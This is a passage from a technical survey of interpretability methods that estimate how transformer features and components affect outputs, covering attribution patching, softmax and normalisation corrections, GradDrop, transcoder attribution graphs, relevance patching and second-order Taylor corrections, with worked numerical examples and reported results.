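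The row that applies to a dictionary feature depends on where the feature acts. A feature that affects only the first position's key changes one score, and its small effect is real. A feature at the position that sends the query can change both scores. When it does, its exact effect is −0.786, and the clean-end gradient misses nearly all of it because the two positions together hold almost all the attention. The same is true of an earlier feature that feeds both keys. In these cases, a path average or an exact softmax does help.

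### Estimating a joint change with a higher temperature

Edin and colleagues want influential positions to score highly even when others could replace them. They compare the problem to a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

Their method, temperature-adjusted softmax gradients, leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the softmax, and uses the resulting flatter weights in the derivative. Scores of 6, 6 and 0 become 3, 3 and 0, which raises the third weight from 0.001 to 0.024. The slope for each of the first two scores rises from 0.0006 to 0.0119, and the estimate for lowering both by 8 changes from −0.010 to −0.190. The new estimate is still a quarter of the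 true joint effect, and an implementation that also differentiates the division by 2 would halve the estimate.

Flatter weights also increase some gradients where there is no redundancy. In the running example with only one other position, they raise the slope at a = 6 from 0.0025 to 0.045. For a feature that lowers a to −2, the estimate goes from −0.020 to −0.361, closer to the true change of −0.878. But for a feature that lowers a only to 5, the new estimate is −0.045, about ten times the true change of −0.004.

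To find out how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues examined language models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters:

1. They multiplied each attention weight by its slope g and kept the sets of weights that contained at least one of the top 1% of these products. A set here means one head's weights for one query.
2. They kept the sets in which at least two positions had a weight above 0.01.
3. They counted a set as self-repair if the standard deviation of g across those positions was less than 10% of its mean.

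In every input, there were cases where suppressing the two highest scores together had a larger effect than the two single effects combined. The average number of these cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. The temperature-adjusted gradients matched the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did.

The counts show that self-repair is common among influential attention weights, but not how common it is across all attention. A text of a few hundred tokens can produce tens of thousands of sets of weights. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, since they were meant to collect enough cases to plot. The tests used attention scores as units, so the counts don't show how many dictionary features have their influence hidden in this way.

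Edin and colleagues say that a joint estimate is appropriate only if an intervention would change several interacting scores, and that otherwise the single effect is. For a component in an early layer, it is hard to tell which scores in later layers will change, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth. Their method assumes that all the interacting scores change. They chose the temperature of 2 using one model and two datasets, without a theoretical derivation, and the best value varied between models and datasets.

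### Products

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Many newer models also multiply two vectors in each MLP layer, one gating the other. If both factors depend on the same feature, the gradient can count its effect twice.

In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input x = 3 produces a query of 4x = 12 and a key of 5x = 15, so the attention score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to zero reduces the score to zero, a true change of −180. The slope of the score at x = 3 is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by the change in x of −3 gives an estimate of −360. The estimate is too large because the first term holds the key at 15 and the second holds the query at 12, although both fall to zero.

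Here, moving the linearization point solves the problem. The score is 20x², so its slope is 40x. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate is also zero. At the midpoint, x = 1.5, the slope is 60 and the estimate is exactly −180. Averaging the gradient over the full path, or over just its two ends, gives the same answer. The midpoint is exact for any product of two quantities that change linearly, because the slope then changes at a constant rate.

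Edin and colleagues instead keep the clean-end gradient and divide it by two wherever the model multiplies two factors. They call this gradient normalisation, although it has nothing to do with layer normalisation. They apply it to query-key products, products of attention weights and values, and gated MLP layers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, also use a factor of one half for gates. The rule requires no extra passes, but it gives the exact effect only in special cases:

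| Change to the input | True change in score | Clean-end estimate | Half of it | Midpoint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 | −180 |
| x from 3 to 2 | −100 | −120 | −60 | −100 |
| x from 3 to 2.7 | −34.2 | −36 | −18 | −34.2 |
| x from 3 to 0, but only in the query | −180 | −180 | −90 | −180 |

The third row is the most relevant to dictionary features. If ten features each contribute 0.3 to x, removing one changes the score by −34.2. The ordinary gradient's estimate of this change is 5% off, while the halved gradient's estimate is almost 50% too small. But the ten halved estimates add up to −180, the effect of removing all ten features. Halving therefore divides the effect of a joint change among the features, as a shared path does, but poorly estimates the effect of changing one small feature.

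The last row shows the limitation that Edin and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing by two is too coarse when a component contributes much more to the query than to the key. Repeated halving can also distort comparisons between routes. If a feature influences the output through the values of three successive heads, the rule reduces that route's gradient to one eighth but leaves the gradient of a direct route along the residual stream unchanged. If the attention weights stay the same, the full gradient through the values would have been correct.

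### Normalisation

Most transformers normalise the activation vector before each attention and MLP layer, and again before computing the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. A common variant leaves out the subtraction. Both keep the vector's length roughly constant, so rescaling the whole vector beforehand has almost no effect on the next layer.

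Normalisation can shrink gradients. Part of a feature's direction usually points along the activation vector, and normalisation removes the effect of that part. The gradient is also inversely proportional to the vector's length. Kramár and colleagues use a simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length. Suppose one component supplies the 3 in the vector (3, 4) and another supplies the 4. The vector's length is 5, so it normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first component leaves (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The second component's contribution grows from 0.8 to 1 although the component itself hasn't changed, which is another kind of self-repair.

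Researchers often freeze the scale, which means treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. In the example, they would keep dividing by 5. The following table compares this with the ordinary gradient, both for removing the first component completely and for reducing it by a tenth:

| Change to the first component | True change after normalisation | Clean-end gradient | Frozen scale |
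|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | (−0.600, +0.200) | (−0.384, +0.288) | (−0.600, 0) |
| 3 to 2.7 | (−0.041, +0.029) | (−0.038, +0.029) | (−0.060, 0) |

For the large change, freezing the scale gives the right change in the first entry but misses the growth of the second. For the small change, the ordinary gradient is nearly right, while the frozen version is about 50% too large in the first entry and still misses the change in the second. Taking the gradient at the midpoint improves the estimate for the large change to (−0.616, +0.231), and averaging the gradient over the full path would make it exact.

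In this simplified model, freezing the scale gives the exact answer when the clean and patched vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues find that freezing generally helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often hurts when they are closer together. They expect it to help when patching whole residual-stream vectors, but generally not when patching small units. A dictionary feature usually makes up a small part of the vector, so freezing the scale would tend to worsen the estimate of its exact effect.

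Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much normalisation matters in a real model. They replaced the changing scale in GPT-2's normalisation steps with a constant, one step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. They then used attribution patching on whole residual-stream vectors in GPT-2 small, with 480 prompts about names. Removing normalisation didn't make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), compared with a model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation.

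They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the model probably limit the accuracy of attribution patching. The extra training may also have changed how the model works, so the result doesn't prove that normalisation is harmless in the original. Normalisation should have mattered a lot in this test, though, because replacing an entire residual-stream vector is a large change.

Baroni and colleagues also measured the error caused by freezing the scale. They removed each attention head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token in GPT-2 small, and compared the true change with an estimate that kept the old scale. The average error was 49% of the average effect, and zero in the model without normalisation. The error may be smaller when the target is the difference between two logits, because rescaling multiplies the contributions to all the logits by the same factor.

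Freezing the scale measures what a component would contribute if the others were not rescaled in response. Edin and colleagues want this measure because they regard the rescaling as compensation that hides a component's importance. But a researcher who wants to predict the result of a real intervention has to include the rescaling.

### Which of the three modifications matters

Edin and colleagues combine the higher softmax temperature, the halving rule and the frozen scale in a method called gradient interaction modifications (GIM). It needs no more forward or backward passes than attribution patching, and it finds strong circuits on the MIB benchmark. To see what each modification contributes, they scored input tokens with the full method and with each modification removed in turn. They then replaced progressively more of the highest-scoring tokens with whitespace and measured the average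 fall in the model's output. A larger fall means the scores identified more influential tokens.

The table gives results for Google's Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes/no questions. It also lists the number of model-dataset combinations, out of 30, where the average score was lower without each modification.

| Modification | GIM without it (full GIM: 0.59) | Ordinary gradient with only this added (unmodified: 0.09) | Combinations with a lower score without it |
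|---|---|---|---|
| Halving at products | 0.09 | 0.44 | 30 of 30 |
| Frozen normalisation scale | 0.37 | 0.08 | 22 of 30 |
| Softmax temperature of 2 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 17 of 30 |

Of the modifications, halving matters most. The temperature change, which corrects for self-repair, matters least, and removing it raised Qwen-2.5 1.5B's score on five of the six datasets. The modifications also depend on each other. For Gemma-2 2B, freezing the scale had no effect on its own, but removing it from the full method lowered the score by more than a third.

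The test replaces many tokens together, much as circuit tests replace many edges, so these results don't conflict with the examples in which halving and freezing made single effects less accurate. The test also scores input tokens rather than dictionary features, so it is weak evidence about the effect of changing one internal feature.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. The total effect is the sum of the two. Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect of −2.0 and an indirect effect of +1.8, because a later layer compensates for most of the change, so the total effect is −0.2. If the gradient estimate of the direct effect is exact but that of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is −2.0 + 1.98 = −0.02, which is ten times too small.

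A better linearization point can help, since averaging the gradient along the path for this one component would give the exact total. But the estimate has to be very accurate, because a 1% error in the indirect effect changes the total by 9%.

Kramár and colleagues propose a method called GradDrop, which breaks up the cancellation instead of trying to estimate it precisely. For each layer ℓ, they set the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This has the same effect on the gradient as holding the layer's output at its clean value. They multiply the remaining gradient by the change in the component's activation as usual, which gives an estimate Eₗ. For a model with L layers, the score on one pair of prompts is

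score = (1/(L − 1)) × Σₗ |Eₗ|

The divisor is L − 1 rather than L because dropping the component's own layer removes all of its routes and gives an estimate of zero.

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers, and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, −2.0. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 layers leaves the original estimate of −0.02. The score is (2.0 + 22 × 0.02)/23 ≈ 0.106, about five times the original estimate. The component therefore ranks higher and is more likely to be tested with a real intervention.

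The score does not estimate the exact effect. If the direct and indirect effects cancelled perfectly, the true total would be zero, but the score would still be about 0.087. GradDrop also discards the sign of the effect. Both limitations are acceptable for choosing candidates for exact tests, but not for assigning values to the edges of a circuit.

Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop should rarely hide a component that the ordinary estimate would find. The total gradient is the sum of the gradients along every route through the later layers, and dropping a layer removes only the routes through it. Suppose a component in a 24-layer model acts through only three later layers. Excluding those three and the component's own layer, there are 20 layers that can be dropped without changing its estimate. Its GradDrop score is therefore at least 20/23, or about 87%, of the size of the ordinary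 estimate.

The method needs one extra backward pass per layer but no extra forward passes. Above the dropped layer, the gradients are the same as in the ordinary backward pass, so reusing them reduces the extra computation to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 backward passes, where L is the number of layers. For 24 layers, that is 12.5 passes instead of 24.

The direct evidence for cancellation comes from MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, on the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. For the most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect and got 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 for all neurons and 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that the total effect is only about 8% of the size of the direct effect, so other routes must have cancelled most of the direct effect.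 The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its false negative. Two indirect routes might have cancelled each other instead, which GradDrop can also reveal.

This is a small sample, and the benefit depends on the prompts, because cancellation often occurs on one pair of prompts but not on another. Averaging effect sizes over many pairs therefore reduces the problem. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop only for single pairs and ordinary attribution patching for larger sets. They also leave GradDrop out of their method for edges, because scoring the edges separately can reveal which routes cancel. The same reasoning applies to circuits of dictionary features, unless the researcher has already discarded the feature because its total effect is small, as in Mueller's example of the boulder and the hiker.

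## Freezing the nonlinear parts instead of choosing a point

The linearization point matters because the slope changes between a feature's clean value and its patch value. Some researchers avoid the choice by altering the model to keep the slope constant. They replace each MLP layer with sparse features and hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on the original prompt. The map from one set of features to the inputs of the next is then linear. In the altered model, a gradient taken at either value, a gradient averaged along the path between them and an intervention all give the same effect on those inputs, though the original model may respond differently.

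### How transcoders make the link linear

How much a feature changes an MLP layer's output depends on where each neuron is on its activation function, and therefore on everything else in the activation vector. A transcoder bypasses the neurons. It reads the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y from a sparse set of features:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b)

ŷ = W_D f

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, train it like an SAE, except that ŷ has to match y instead of x.

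The transcoder still contains a ReLU, but applies it to each feature separately. Suppose an upstream feature has strength fᵤ and direction vᵤ, and the downstream feature's encoder vector is e. The upstream feature contributes fᵤ × (e · vᵤ) to z, the downstream feature's value before the ReLU. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same on every prompt.

If the upstream feature is at another token position, an attention head has to carry its information. The contribution through one head is

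fᵤ × w × (e · Hvᵤ)

where w is the attention weight and H combines the head's value and output weights. In the real model, w also depends on the features. Holding it constant makes the contribution proportional to fᵤ, and holding the normalisation scale constant does the same for normalisation.

In the running example, removing a feature of strength 8 lowers the attention weight from 0.998 to 0.119. Suppose that, at full attention, the head copies this feature in a way that adds 4 to z, and copies other features at the same position that add 10. With frozen attention, removing the feature lowers z by about 4.0. In the real model, the lower attention weight also removes most of the other features' contribution, so z falls from about 14.0 to 1.2, a drop of 12.8.

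### Linear computation graphs

Ge and colleagues built such a graph for GPT-2 small, using SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLP layers. Each node is an active feature, and each edge is the fixed slope between two features at the observed attention weights. A downstream feature's activation is then a sum of contributions from upstream features and error terms.

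In one case, they traced a feature that is active inside square brackets. An upstream feature for opening brackets supplied about 104% of the traced feature's activation just after the first bracket, but 314% after a nested pair had closed. A contribution can exceed 100% when others are negative, and here a feature for closing brackets reduced the activation.

One could find a circuit by making a single backward pass and then deleting the features with low scores. The remaining scores would still include effects that pass through deleted features. Suppose an early feature's score is 0.5, of which 0.4 passes through a feature that falls below the threshold. Ordinary pruning leaves the early feature's score at 0.5, although only 0.1 reaches the output through the circuit.

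Hierarchical attribution deletes features during the backward pass instead:

1. Start at the target and move backwards through the graph.
2. At each feature, multiply the gradient that has arrived by the feature's strength.
3. If the product is below the threshold, set the gradient to zero, so that nothing passes further back through this feature.
4. Otherwise, keep the feature and continue.

The early feature in the example now scores 0.1. On 20 prompts about names, this method recovered more of the correct answer's logit than ordinary pruning did with the same number of features. But the threshold is positive, so the rule also deletes every feature with a negative score, no matter how large its magnitude. For example, it would remove the closing-bracket feature from an explanation of the bracket feature.

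Ge and colleagues measure a circuit without any intervention. They prove that the target's activation equals the sum of the scores of the nodes with no inputs, such as embedding features. They regard avoiding interventions as an advantage because other components can compensate when one is deleted. But a measure calculated entirely inside the frozen graph can't show whether the graph disagrees with the real model. Their procedure also deletes the error terms first, although the transcoders explained only 73% to 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

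### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can then replace a chain of similar features that pass the same information from layer to layer.

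When these features replaced the MLP layers, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts. The "local replacement model" for a single prompt therefore adds the error terms back as constants and freezes the attention weights and normalisation scales. It gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it can still respond to a change differently from the original model.

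They compute the edges of the attribution graph as follows:

1. Run the original model and store the feature strengths, error terms, attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Choose a target feature and start a backward pass from its encoder vector.
3. Block the gradient at the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales. It can still travel along the residual stream and through the information that the heads copy.
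4. For each upstream feature, take the dot product of the gradient with its direction at each layer it writes to, and add these up.
5. Multiply the sum by the upstream feature's strength.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. To limit this, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) restricts attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

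The edges into a feature add up exactly to z, its value before the threshold. Suppose a feature receives 3 and −1 from two upstream features and 0.5 from an error term, so z = 2.5. Removing the first upstream feature in the frozen model lowers z by 3, to −0.5. The downstream feature's strength falls by only 2.5, because it can't go below zero. Freezing therefore makes the step to z linear but leaves the threshold nonlinear, so an effect that passes through several features can still depend on which of them switch on or off.

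For effects along longer routes, Ameisen and colleagues calculate an influence score. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total. In the example, the edges become 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. With A as the table of these values, the sum over all routes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This score is useful for ranking features and removing unimportant ones, but it does not estimate an exact effect. It discards the signs, so two routes that cancel each other both count as influence.

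### Agreement with interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence scores by removing each feature in the original model and measuring how much later features changed relative to their original strengths. The rank correlation between influence scores and measured changes averaged 0.72 across 20 prompts. This is direct evidence on pairs of dictionary features, and it supports using the graph to choose which effects to test. However, a rank correlation doesn't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

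In a second test, the researchers applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the squared size of the true change. A cosine of 0.8 alone implies an error of at least 36%, so most of the error was in the direction. Over more layers, the sizes of the two changes diverged severely. The researchers suspect this is because the normalisation scales in the replacement model don't respond to the change.

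Both tests also kept the original model's attention weights frozen, so they can't measure how much error frozen attention causes. Under these conditions, a direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the intervention follows nearly the same fixed weights that were used to compute the edge. The tests therefore mainly check whether the change then spreads to further features as the graph predicts.

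*DifFRACT* (2026) repeated the pairwise test on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model. The paper compared influence scores with the effects of removing single features in the unmodified model, among the top 30 features of each graph. The agreement was similar to what Ameisen and colleagues had found, although the two tests aren't identical.

Another limit is activity that the features don't explain, which the graph represents as error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the answer that passes only through features. On one representative prompt, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with ordinary ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the average score on 100 prompts by 0.04 by allocating the active features across layers instead of giving each layer a fixed number. In one of the worst cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for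 malware written with scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

### Features that switch on or off

A graph of active features leaves out any inactive features that an intervention would activate. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters for top-k SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Li's graphs use the ordinary gradient through one block of the model instead of freezing its nonlinear parts, but they keep the set of active features fixed, as graphs with frozen nonlinear parts do.

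Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the total change, on average. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because their strengths change gradually around zero. Cross-layer transcoders use a JumpReLU, which makes a feature's strength jump at a threshold without fixing how many features can be active, so the top-k figures may not apply to them.

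Li then tested a remedy that estimates the change in each feature's input and then applies the exact selection rule. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the median error after removing a feature fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The result would be exact if the block were linear along the intervention. A transcoder graph with frozen attention and normalisation meets that condition for the frozen model.

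Selecting again from all the features is essential. On the same SAEs, with milder interventions included, the error was 0.033 with this step. It rose to 0.516 when Li updated every input but kept the old cutoff.

These results are compatible with Farnik and colleagues' finding that the slopes were accurate for 97.7% of feature pairs. A few features that switch on or off can account for most of the total change even if the estimates for nearly all pairs are right.

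Selecting the active features again improved the predicted feature strengths, but when Li wrote those strengths back into the model, the estimated effect on subject–verb agreement became less accurate. The features that switched on or off changed the activation vector more than the model itself did. In the real model, the SAE's error term offsets part of the change from each switch.

### Explaining where a head attends

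Freezing attention leaves some behaviour unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the important step. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options without showing how the model had identified the correct option.

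Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. If the activation vectors at the query and key positions are each written as a sum of features, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ fⱼ (vᵢ · Wvⱼ) + terms involving constants and errors

where i runs over the features at the query position, j runs over those at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Ge and colleagues had used the same decomposition on GPT-2 small. For a text that repeats "WebM", they found that a feature for "Web" at the query position matched a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the key position.

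Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. They can't score every route through several layers of heads separately because there are too many, so they use residual-stream SAEs at every layer, which limits each edge to one layer of heads. But these SAEs don't replace the MLP layers, so the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and the choice of linearization point matters again.

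In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads matched query features with a key feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers reduced this feature at the "Sally" position, only where the selected heads computed their scores, the model gave generic aunts' names instead. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate.

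On the multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature at the key position attracted the heads' attention. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. These interventions support the explanations in a few chosen cases, but they don't measure how accurately the pair scores predict effects in general.

The decomposition explains the scores before the softmax. A head may attend to a position because that position's score is high or because the other positions' scores are low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other positions mattered. The scores could still supply the missing step in a softmax correction. If a feature occurs only at the key position and the normalisation scale stays fixed, removing the feature lowers the score by exactly the sum of its terms. In the running example, that sum is 8, and recomputing the softmax with the lowered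 score gives the correct attention weight of 0.119.

But there are many terms. With 300 active features at each position, one head has 90,000 pairs for a single query and key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead attributes scores to groups of directions and reports how much of each score remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs.

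### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) freezes parts of the model without training a transcoder. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues base it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer, using rules meant to preserve the total. They use these rules to calculate a coefficient for each activation, and put it in place of the gradient in attribution patching:

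estimated effect = (patch activation − clean activation) · coefficient

In a transformer, RelP alters the backward pass. It freezes the normalisation scale, as gradient interaction modifications do, and halves the gradient at gates. It also treats part of each activation function as a constant. GELU, for example, multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1, and RelP holds this factor at its clean value. The slope it uses is therefore that of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve, while the ordinary gradient is the slope of the tangent at that point.

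| Change in z | True change in GELU | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| 1 to 0.9 | −0.107 | −0.108 | −0.084 |
| 1 to −3 | −0.845 | −4.333 | −3.365 |

RelP is exact when the patch reduces the neuron's input z to zero. The ordinary gradient is better for a small change, such as removing one of many contributing features. Neither works well when the patch moves z far below zero.

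Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact interventions on 100 pairs of prompts about names. They patched whole components in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects for four of those models.

| Component and method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Pythia-70M | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.230 |
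| Residual stream, RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.898 | 0.549 |
| Attention outputs, attribution patching | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.981 | 0.395 |
| Attention outputs, RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.569 |
| MLP outputs, attribution patching | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.507 | 0.471 |
| MLP outputs, RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.622 |

The improvement is large for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, but RelP is much less accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The researchers left out the rule that freezes attention weights, so estimates of effects through attention scores still use the ordinary softmax slope, and saturation remains a problem.

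They also used RelP to find circuits of SAE features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by averaging gradients over ten steps along a path, but RelP needed only one backward pass. RelP did better when the circuits excluded the error terms of the attention and MLP layers. Like other circuit tests, this one doesn't measure how accurately the method estimates the effect of a single feature.

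Arora, Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They also froze the attention weights. They selected circuits with RelP or ten-step path averages, then tested them in the original model by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. With MLP neurons as units, a RelP circuit of only about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, a clear improvement over path averages. The improvement was slight for SAE features of MLP outputs, and there was none for SAE features of the residual stream.

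RelP's advantage on neurons therefore doesn't carry over fully to dictionary features. RelP can also select mostly the same neurons as path averaging. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and eight-step path averages shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B.

The strong result with frozen attention may depend on the task. Each pair of sentences in the test by Arora and colleagues has the same layout and differs mainly in whether a noun is singular or plural, so the heads may attend to the same positions in both. On a task where the answer depends on attending to the right position, a neuron that affects only where the heads attend would get a score of zero.

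## Curvature corrections and exact spot checks

RelP and frozen attention change the slope used in an estimate. A researcher can instead keep the ordinary gradient and estimate the error it produces. Zhang and Wang calculate part of this error from second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues measure the error exactly for a few components and use the result to correct the estimates for the others.

### Adding the quadratic term

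The Taylor expansion splits the error of attribution patching into two parts:

exact effect − gradient estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic term and add it to the estimate. The Hessian H is too large to compute in full, since it has almost 17 million entries for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. But the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ:

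1. Compute the gradient g at the clean activation and keep the record of the operations that produced it.
2. Take the dot product g · δ, treating δ as a constant. This gives a single number.
3. Make a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ, which describes how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ and δ, halve it, and add it to the gradient estimate.

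For a dictionary feature, δ is the change in strength multiplied by the feature's direction v, so the correction is ½ × (change in strength)² × vᵀHv.

In the earlier query-key example, the attention score is 20x² and x falls from 3 to 0. The gradient estimate is −360 and the second derivative is 40, so the correction is ½ × 40 × 9 = 180. The corrected estimate is −180, which is exact because the score is quadratic in x.

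For other functions, the correction leaves out a remainder whose size is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian varies along the path. This limit grows with the cube of ‖δ‖, so the correction works well for small changes but can overshoot for large ones.

### Several smaller corrections

To handle large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps s = δ/K. They compute a new gradient gₖ and Hessian-vector product Hₖs at the start of each step and add up the results:

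estimate = Σₖ (gₖ · s + ½ sᵀHₖs)

The remainder for one step is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). Over K steps, the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), so doubling K reduces this bound to a quarter.

The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because L₃ depends on the whole path. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from Hessian-vector products at three points per path. The resulting one-step bound held for 82% of attention head and prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the Hessian varied most. Marks and colleagues had also found that clean-end gradients work badly for dictionary features near the input.

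### Results for attention heads

The main experiments patch the output of one attention head at a time. Zhang and Wang average the estimation errors for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divide by the range of the exact effects. The path averages in the table move one head at a time, so they should converge to the exact effect as the number of points increases.

| Model and task | Ordinary gradient | One correction | Five steps | Path average, ten points |
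|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

Five correction steps and a ten-point path average each take ten backward passes per head. The two methods differed significantly on only two of nine combinations of model and task, both involving names, and the five-step method did better on these by just 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. The placement of the points on the path could matter more than the choice between these methods. If a path average uses the midpoints of K equal intervals, its error bound is L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²), a quarter of the bound for K correction steps, and it takes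 half as many backward passes.

On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. The patch there is too large for a quadratic approximation around the clean point. Using three or more steps removed the overshoot.

On the same task, the path average still had an error of 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35, although more points should bring it closer to the exact effect. The multi-step method also levelled off at about 18%. If both integrals have converged to the wrong value, the gradients and the measured effects probably correspond to slightly different interventions. The large errors on factual prompts may have the same cause, since neither method reduced them much. Those errors are therefore weak evidence about how badly a single gradient fails.

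Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the head for repeated names mentioned earlier, is a clearer case. Its exact effect is 0.765, and one correction raises the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404. The correction also moves the head from 27th to 12th in the ranking, closer to its true rank of 7th. Even here, the quadratic term accounts for only 39% of the error. Correcting all the heads raises the overlap between the estimated and true top ten from 80% to 90%, and for the top fifteen from 93% to 100%.

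The correction also reduced the error for SAE features in GPT-2 small, although those estimates were already accurate.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction as a warning:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient estimate|

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. For the head above, the correction is 0.230, so the score is 0.230/0.174 ≈ 1.32. The proposed workflow is to estimate every component's effect with attribution patching, flag the components whose score exceeds a threshold, and correct only their estimates.

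In a sample of 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40%. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. On GPT-2 small's name task, correcting only the heads with a score above 0.1 gave 91% of the full improvement with 26% of the compute.

Counting compute this way is a problem because the numerator of the score is the correction itself. Once a researcher has computed a component's score, the corrected estimate requires no further passes. The score saves compute only if it comes from an approximation that takes less compute than the correction, or if the next step takes more, such as a multi-step correction or an exact intervention.

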